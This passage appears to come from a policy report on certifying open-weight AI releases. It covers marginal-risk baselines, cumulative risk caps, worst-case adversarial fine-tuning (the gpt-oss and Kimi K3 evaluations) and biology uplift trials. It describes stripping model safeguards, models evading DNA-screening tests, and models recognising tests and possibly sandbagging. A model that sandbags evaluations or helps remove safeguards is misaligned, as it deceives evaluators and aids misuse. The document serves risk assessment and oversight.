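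*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. This seems right, since absolute figures count the people harmed. But relative figures are easier to obtain. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute probabilities, while comparisons can still be informative. An assessor might be fairly confident that a model raises hospital attackers' success rate by half, but know only that the current rate is between 0.02% and 0.5%. With 200 attempts a year, the release would then add between 0.02 and 0.5 incidents a year. The assessor should publish the whole range and compare its upper end with the limit.

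Most models could contribute to several types of harm, so the assessor repeats the calculation for each type, multiplies each result by a weight for severity and adds them up. The total can hide important differences between risks. Suppose each hospital incident kills two people, so the release adds 0.2 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that one group a year attempts a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people, and the release raises its chance of success from 0.001% to 0.003%. This adds 0.00002 expected successful attacks a year, which is also 0.2 expected deaths. A government could reasonably be much less willing to accept the second increase, which triples the risk of an attack from which a country may not recover. The EU Code requires developers to find both the overall risk and each identified systemic risk acceptable. A certificate could likewise set a limit for each type of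 harm, so that a good result on fraud could not offset a bad one on biological weapons.

The basic formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the release attracts new attackers, the assessor has to compare the two totals:

**added incidents per year = (attempts with the release × chance with it) − (attempts without it × chance without it)**

If a release raises the number of attempts on hospitals from 200 to 300 a year and the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.15%, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.2 to 0.45 a year. Of that 0.25 increase, 0.1 comes from the original 200 attempts succeeding more often and 0.15 from the 100 new ones. Even if the chance of success stayed at 0.10%, the extra attempts would raise the total to 0.3. A laboratory test that measures only how often attacks succeed would not detect that increase.

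Open releases can increase attempts by making them cheap, as AISI's $1.19 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest. They can also make attempts easier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups of potential misusers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't remove them themselves. Newcomers will often be less skilled than existing attackers, so an assessor should estimate the number of attempts and their chance of success separately for each group, instead of assuming that the extra 100 attempts are as likely to succeed as the rest.

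The same calculation applies to accidents if the assessor counts uses instead of attempts. Williams and colleagues note that harms such as bad health advice probably grow with the number of users. A popular model could therefore add more accidents than an obscure one with the same faults.

### The choice of baseline

The chance of success without the release depends on what people would use instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose, which allows several baselines. The table applies four of them to the hospital example, with 200 attempts a year and a 0.15% chance of success with the new model. The other percentages are invented.

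| Baseline | Chance without the release | Added incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rates before modern AI | 0.05% | 0.20 |
| Web search and other present-day tools without AI | 0.06% | 0.18 |
| Closed models, with their monitoring and refusals | 0.10% | 0.10 |
| Best open model already out | 0.14% | 0.02 |

The release looks ten times as dangerous against the first baseline as against the last, though nothing about the model has changed.

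A baseline without AI has the advantage of not changing as new models are released. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates this baseline from historical rates and case studies, which experts then review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for separate combinations of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware against small businesses, and then estimates the risk if every attacker in the scenario made full use of AI. This approach works well for estimating how much AI as a whole adds to cybercrime, but applied to a single release, it would attribute to that release all the risk that earlier models had already added.

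Experiments on weapons and hacking usually use web search as the baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SB 53 sets a similar baseline in law. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help the developer of a model that carries out an attack itself.

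To compare an open model with a closed one, an assessor needs to estimate how well the closed model's safeguards work rather than assume that they always do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) warns against treating closed releases as inherently safer, because people can also get round the protections on hosted models.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how much a risk assessment can depend on the last baseline in the table. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release seemed to add little to what anyone could already download. But the best models on the test, open and closed, were within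 five points of the estimated score of human experts, and an assessor who had compared gpt-oss with web search might have concluded that it added much more.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, accept that OpenAI's comparison may seem sensible but object that it relied on a changing baseline and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that other developers' safety policies often don't specify whether the baseline includes existing AI models, and recommends that they do. A certificate could at least require every applicant to specify this, which would take almost no effort.

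### Kapoor and Bommasani's six steps

Kapoor and colleagues propose a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of open models, one type of misuse at a time. It adapts threat analysis from computer security, and each step supplies part of the calculation above.

1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the misuse, describes how it would happen and specifies who would attempt it with what resources. This fixes the type of harm and the group whose attempts matter.
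2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How much of this harm already occurs without open models? The answer gives the number of incidents in the baseline.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties. They help explain why the present chance of success is no higher.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. One that produces more illegal images than the police can investigate overwhelms a defence.
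5. **Judge how easily defenders could respond.** They may adopt new protections, some of which may use the same model, and bring the chance of success back down.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A forecast that running a model will become much cheaper, for example, affects the expected number of attempts.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. The researchers also knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Sexual images of real people made without consent posed a considerable added risk, in their judgment. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but fine-tuned open models let unskilled people make them of a specific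 person, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. There were already victims, and good defences were hard to find.

The hacking judgment dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Open models have since completed large parts of simulated network attacks in AISI's tests, so an assessor would have to repeat at least steps four and five. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their assumptions down, which makes it easy to see which parts of the analysis need redoing.

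The paper also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The risks in those six studies may be real, but the studies alone could not show that open models had increased them. The paper acknowledges that its framework cannot assess kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of, and that it does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits. An applicant who completed all six steps would still have to meet the other two criteria for a certificate.

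### The European rule for similar models

The EU Code includes a baseline in its rules. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer does not have to get an independent outside evaluation or publish a summary of its risk report.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. For a rival's model, the Code presumes the developer knows enough only if it has everything needed for a full assessment. That includes downloadable weights, but they may not be enough if the rival never described the model's training or safeguards.

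The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on up-to-date tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in design, safeguards or conditions of use that could materially increase the risk. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for what it doesn't know.

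The last condition matters most for open weights. An open model could match a closed reference model on every test and still be riskier, because users can remove its safeguards. The Code lists release strategy and the removal of guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. On a careful reading, it should therefore seldom allow a developer to rely on a closed model's good safety record when releasing an open one.

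A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. If the weights are already public, the skipped evaluation may reveal a danger only after it is too late to withdraw them. An authority that adopted the European rule for certificates would do better to keep requiring an outside evaluation of every open release near a risk limit, however similar the model is to its predecessors.

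### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of acceptable increases can lead to an unacceptable total. If ten open models appear one after another and each raises the risk by 5% over the last, the total risk rises by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). In the hospital example, incidents go from 0.2 to 0.33 a year. A regulator with a 10% limit per release would approve all ten, yet refuse a single release that raised the risk by 50%.

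The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk could rise undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* concludes that regulators must not make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier open releases. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that developers could exploit the rule by taking smaller steps more often. It also notes that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year.

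The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if each model is more dangerous than the one before. The risk from ten equally capable models would not compound in this way, because an attacker gains little from a second copy of the same ability. They could still raise the risk somewhat because, as Williams and colleagues observe, people may combine models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than any one of them allows.

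The authority could keep the baseline fixed by measuring every model against the tools available when the scheme began. The tenth release would then show the full 63% increase, but so would an eleventh model that merely matched the tenth. The authority would refuse the eleventh model for an increase that other developers had caused, and the refusal would prevent very little harm.

A cumulative cap limits the total risk directly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they compare models at the margin. With a cap of 0.25 hospital incidents a year, the first four 5% increases would bring the total to 0.243, and the fifth would exceed the cap at 0.255. This is unfair to the fifth developer, whose release would be blocked because the first four had used nearly all of the allowed increase. A cap on the rate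 of increase, which the LessWrong post tentatively suggests, would spread the allowed increase over time but would never stop the total from rising.

Defenders can also lower the total that counts against a cap. If hospitals improved their networks enough to halve the success rate, the total would fall from 0.243 to about 0.12. Tse and colleagues include society's defences in their definition of a threshold, so the same model may be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. They also recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which a release is acceptable, and that open models face lower capability thresholds than closed ones.

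They also suggest lighter checks for open models well below the best closed ones, which fits less well with a cap. Since the closed models keep improving, a model that needed the most intensive testing in January could qualify for simplified testing by December without becoming any less dangerous. The framework's fixed red lines, which mark outcomes it treats as unacceptable, have to prevent that.

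European transport regulators avoid the problem with a stricter comparison. Under the principle Williams and colleagues describe, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. A 5% increase in risk would fail, so increases could not compound. The principle is harder to apply to open models, however, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new model adds to those people have already downloaded.

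### When an equal model is already public

One objection to any fixed baseline or cap is that refusing to certify a model achieves little if a comparable one is already public, because attackers will use that one. The refusal also deprives everyone else of whatever the new model does better, perhaps in a language or scientific field where the older one is weak.

Several companies have built this reasoning into their safety policies. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published policies referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, though OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival. Meta's policy sets its critical threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Taken literally,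 two equally dangerous models published on the same day would both pass that test, because neither would be uniquely responsible.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are and whether relaxing its own would raise the total risk, and it may have little evidence on any of these. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more people.

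The first two difficulties are smaller for open weights, because an assessor can download the rival model and run the same tests on both. But the assessor should compare more than test scores. An equally capable new model may be much cheaper to run or easier to install, which could lead to more attempts at misuse. It may also reach new users who have accidents with it.

The argument is much weaker when the equal model does not exist yet. A developer may reason that a rival will publish a similar model within three months, so releasing first adds only three months of risk. In the hospital example, a release that adds 0.1 incidents a year would add only 0.025 in total. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could all behave recklessly because each expects the others to. An authority can prevent this by comparing a release only with models that are already public.

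The certifying authority could combine these replies by requiring every applicant to report both the increase in risk over the best comparable open model and the total increase since a fixed date. While the total stayed below the cap, the authority would accept small increases. Once the total reached the cap, it would certify only models that added no measurable risk to what was already public. In the hospital example, it would refuse the fifth model if that model was 5% more dangerous than the fourth, but approve it if the two were equally dangerous. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains such a rule.

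This scheme limits only the developers who need a certificate. If a foreign laboratory published a model that took the total to 0.30 incidents a year, the total would already exceed the cap, and domestic models up to that level would pass because refusing them would achieve little. The most dangerous open model published anywhere would then set the effective limit. The second figure would still show how far the total had risen, and therefore how much hospitals and other likely targets needed to improve their defences.

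## Testing the model as a malicious user could change it

To estimate how much a release would raise the risk, an assessor has to know what the model can do, including after somebody has altered it. A test of the published model can miss this, because a model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero whether or not it has the skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenAI published in August 2025, scored zero on detailed questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers gave a copy further training, it scored higher than human experts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of open-source testing tools, measures this difference between a model with and without its safeguards.

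Altered copies are easy to find. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, tested 27 models for terrorist misuse, including two with their safeguards removed, and found almost no guardrails left in those two.

Modifying a model can also make it more capable. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's scores well above those advertised. They call such untapped abilities "capability overhangs" and consider them poorly understood in open models.

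### Choosing the harms and the adversary

In worst-case testing, evaluators alter the model as a capable malicious user might and then measure what it can do. Casper and colleagues note that no standard procedure exists. An authority could develop one from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and the criticism of that study.

The assessor first chooses which harms to test for. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. Its researchers altered gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement because they judged that the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change this. That judgment may well have been right for gpt-oss, but applicants who choose their own harms could leave out an inconvenient one. The authority should set the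 list and accept omissions only with evidence.

The assessor then specifies the adversary's skill, data and budget. Published figures for altering a model range from tens of dollars to a million or more. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, included a fine-tuning experiment that used less than $500 of computing. OpenAI imagined an adversary who had at least a million dollars for computing, strong engineering skills and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

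The cost of training an equal model from scratch is a natural upper limit for the assessor's budget, because anyone who can build one alone gains little from the release. Below that limit, the budget should match that of the richest party likely to publish an altered copy, even if the typical misuser is poor, because a fraudster with $100 can download a version on which somebody else spent $1 million. The party that publishes the copy need not be malicious. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result, which OpenAI's study did not cover.

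### Altering the model and measuring it

Evaluators should make at least two altered copies of the model, one trained only to stop refusing requests and the other also trained in the harmful skill. Comparing their scores shows how much of the danger a hobbyist could unlock and how much requires expertise and data.

Both copies need the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line. Casper and colleagues describe a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats but could answer questions about them when researchers supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. A test without such material would have made the model look safer than it was. However, a model with a browser may look up the test's answers, so OpenAI's researchers blocked websites that carried solutions to their hacking challenges.

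The assessor runs several tests for each harm, keeps the test questions out of the training data and puts the best open and closed models through the same tests. Ideally, the assessor alters the comparison models too. The authority should decide what score counts as dangerous before anyone sees the results, and the assessor should report an error range with each result. Small tests have wide error ranges. For example, a model that fails all 41 tasks in a test could still succeed on about 7% of similar tasks.

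### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability on the company's own scale. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

The researchers worked on a near-final version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Training it not to refuse requests brought refusals close to zero and could leave its general abilities intact. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser. In early trials, the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they created extra training material for that skill. For hacking, they trained a copy on 264 competition challenges, in which contestants exploit deliberately flawed software to find a hidden string of text.

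They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High. The table combines the biology results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the release.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Result for altered gpt-oss |
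|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge and planning across five stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%, or 42% for the median expert | Below both expert scores and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
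| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the expert score and o3, above the other open models |

Wallace and colleagues scored the altered model one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, but o3 scores higher in the model card. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card's results are for the released version, so a one-point difference should not decide certification.

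SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking training achieved much less. On professional-level challenges held out of the training set, the altered model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues explain that removing refusals did not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Many of its failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up early, which are general weaknesses that hacking exercises do little to fix. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated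 network attacks unaided.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p is 2%, 69 attempts give a 75% chance of at least one success. But a model that fails once often fails again in the same way. Wallace and colleagues account for this by replacing the number of attempts, k, with k^α, where an α below 1 means that each extra attempt adds less. With α at 0.8, the attacker would need about 200 attempts instead of 69. Fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results, they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a hospital's live network would probably attract attention.

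OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small. They thought gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

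OpenAI's conclusion relies heavily on o3 as a safe reference point. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, because it beat the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. In July 2025, the month before the release, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology. So a model slightly weaker than o3 was probably not far below the threshold.

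The choice of comparison models biased the estimate of added risk in both directions. The researchers did not alter the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated the risk gpt-oss added, which is the safer mistake. For biology, however, they used a version of o3 without refusals, as if attackers could always get past a closed model's safeguards. To the extent that attackers can't, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

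An outside reviewer proposed scoring each refusal by a closed model as zero, to show how much an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that made up most of its tests. That is a reason to choose different questions, and an assessor could run the comparison, under suitable security, on requests that closed models do refuse.

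Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why they may have underestimated the altered model's capabilities. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used basic tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They looked only at test scores, not at how easy the model was to run or fine-tune.

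### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial on o4-mini, a closed model, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training material on faulty laboratory procedures and introduced a test based on procedures not available online.

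METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The reviewers could check how OpenAI had measured the model, but without the thresholds they could not check whether the measurements justified its conclusion.

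OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

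OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review instead of independent tests because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the computing power and expertise to repeat the experiments. A certifying authority would face the same obstacle. It could require applicants to give an approved assessor computing time and technical help, or pay a government institute to do the training. Publishing the thresholds would be much cheaper. METR suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

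### Testing since gpt-oss

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches. Of the 37 families of open models they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four conditions and most met none.

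The RAND finding is about how developers test their models, so it does not show that 36 families were dangerous. A small model with no hazardous skills could meet none of the four conditions and still be harmless. But a regulator who required all four in April 2026 would have had to refuse 36 of the 37 families or wait for their developers to do more work.

Outside researchers have done some of the missing work. Nexairi Mentis reports that the April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found it about as capable as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that it refused significantly fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction. Moonshot had already released the model, so the evaluation could not inform that decision.

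Government institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3, before the weights were due to be published. Moonshot put K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American closed models. The trade publication TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean K3 had done half the work.

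K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes also tested K3 on 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

This was only partly a worst-case test. The evaluators disabled system-level safeguards on the closed models, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on the comparison. But UK AISI and CAISI do not report testing a version of K3 fine-tuned for hacking, and they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One success in ten is also consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The results are best read as a lower limit on what K3 could do for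 an attacker. Fine-tuning for hacking added little to gpt-oss, but that result comes from one model trained on a small set of exercises.

### How a test can mislead

Weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to draw out a model's best performance, can make the model look safer than it is. One sign is that scores keep rising as evaluators allow more attempts, longer runs or better tools. METR asked OpenAI for graphs that would reveal this. On the tacit knowledge test, the researchers had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. This did not raise its score, which is some evidence that they had not missed an easy gain there. Evaluators should also read the failed attempts, because if the model refused or ran out of time, its score may understate its skill.

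The test set-up alone can change the result. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and a filter active, and on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Results differed several-fold between the two set-ups, and a certificate based on only one would have missed the difference.

The training record may show that the adversary's budget was too small, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out has not reached its maximum. The assessor should ask for the whole training curve and, if it has not levelled off, for another run with several times the budget.

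Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. OpenAI stopped reporting high-school hacking challenges for this reason. When every model scores zero, as happened on OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025, the test can't show how close any of them is to succeeding. Assessors need some tasks of intermediate difficulty, or partial scores such as AISI's count of completed steps.

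Public benchmark scores can also mislead if developers train on the questions or on very similar material. Amazon compared models on DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on Amazon's tasks. The baseline can therefore depend heavily on the choice of test, though these results do not prove that anyone trained on the benchmark, because the two sets of tasks differ. An assessor should keep some tests private and replace them regularly.

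Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as Agarwal found K3 almost always did. Such a model might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", although recognising a test is not evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI let some outside testers of GPT-5 read the model's written reasoning to look for signs of sandbagging. Evaluators can also disguise a test as ordinary work and see whether the score changes. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may help too, because it rewards success and so counteracts any tendency to underperform.

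### A safety margin for better methods

Even a well-run test measures only what a model can do with the methods available at the time. After release, attackers can apply newer tools, better training data and improved fine-tuning to the same weights. The assessor therefore has to leave a safety margin between the measured capability and the level that counts as dangerous.

Calculating the margin in odds makes sense because a gain of five percentage points is a much bigger change for a model that starts at 2% than for one that starts at 50%. UK AISI and CAISI use such a scale for hacking, on which a 400-point increase means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

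Suppose an authority considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks, and expects better methods to triple the odds of success over two years. An altered model that completes 20% today has odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures. Tripling the odds to 0.75 would raise its success rate to 43%, so it would pass. One that completes 35% today would reach 62% and fail, even though it is well below the 50% limit when tested. The limit at release is therefore 25%, since tripling the odds from there gives 50%.

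Measurement error reduces the margin. If the 20% result has an error range of 14% to 28%, a cautious authority would start from 28%. Tripling those odds gives 54%, so the model would fail after all. The developer could then pay for more tests to narrow the range, so it has a reason to test thoroughly from the start.

The threefold increase is hypothetical, but an authority could estimate a real figure. It could take open models published one, two and three years ago, alter and equip them using current methods, and compare their new scores with their scores at release. gpt-oss would be a good candidate because OpenAI measured it carefully for its study in 2025.

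The authority must also decide how many years the margin should cover. The weights last indefinitely, but a release adds to the risk only while attackers have nothing better. If new open models overtake old ones within months, a margin of a year or two would cover most of that period. But if regulators succeeded in holding back more dangerous models, a certified model would remain the best available to attackers for longer and would need a wider margin. Wide margins keep some harmless models from the public, so an authority might reserve the widest for harms such as biological attacks, where a single mistake could kill thousands of people.

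## Estimating real incidents from test results

Estimating how many incidents a release would add requires knowing how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed, and capability tests measure neither. A model that outscores virologists on an exam leads to harm only if someone who wants to cause harm obtains it, gets useful help from it, carries out the steps it cannot do for them and gets past the defences.

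### From a score to an attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through the whole sequence for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the number of people able to do this would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, mainly because most of the newly able people are less likely to try than the biology PhDs who could do it already. His 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without the AI.

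Intent is the hardest step to document. Righetti assumes that in any year about 0.3 in a million laboratory-trained biology PhDs would try to make a virus for an attack, a rate too low for anyone to measure. A developer can file case histories of past attackers and the judgments of security experts, but neither shows whether its release will attract new attackers.

A developer can report downloads, hosting prices and hardware requirements as evidence of access. These figures indicate how many people could run the model but not who they are, and they leave out altered copies that circulate under other names. Trials with human participants provide the best evidence of people's ability to use the model.

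Materials and practical steps limit what an attacker can do, even with good advice. Harvard's Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and DNA suppliers among the remaining barriers to biological misuse. A developer can file expert assessments of these barriers, but an employee of a well-equipped laboratory has already passed most of them.

Defences tend to be tested using simplified copies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, includes a test of whether models can disguise dangerous DNA sequences from suppliers' screening. Beam scored 27.9% on average and Kimi K3 scored 46.2%. The test had only ten sequences and used local screening tools instead of real orders. A supplier with better software might catch more sequences, while one that doesn't screen would catch none. The Belfer Center points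 out that existing American frameworks do not bind all suppliers.

### Uplift trials in biology and hacking

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers give one group access to AI, leave another with existing tools, and compare how many people in each complete a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it. Assigning people at random makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled from the start.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which found no significant effect of AI access. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups tried, without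 guidance, to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that carried a fluorescent protein. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

With only nine successes in total, chance could hide a large difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also analysed all five laboratory tasks together, including two outside the main sequence, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a tripling, but it is consistent with a doubling or no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence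 than a planned analysis would be.

Bad advice from the models explains part of this result, which could otherwise be cited as evidence that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the other 29, who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. A null result from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model published in December 2026. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest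 route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills.

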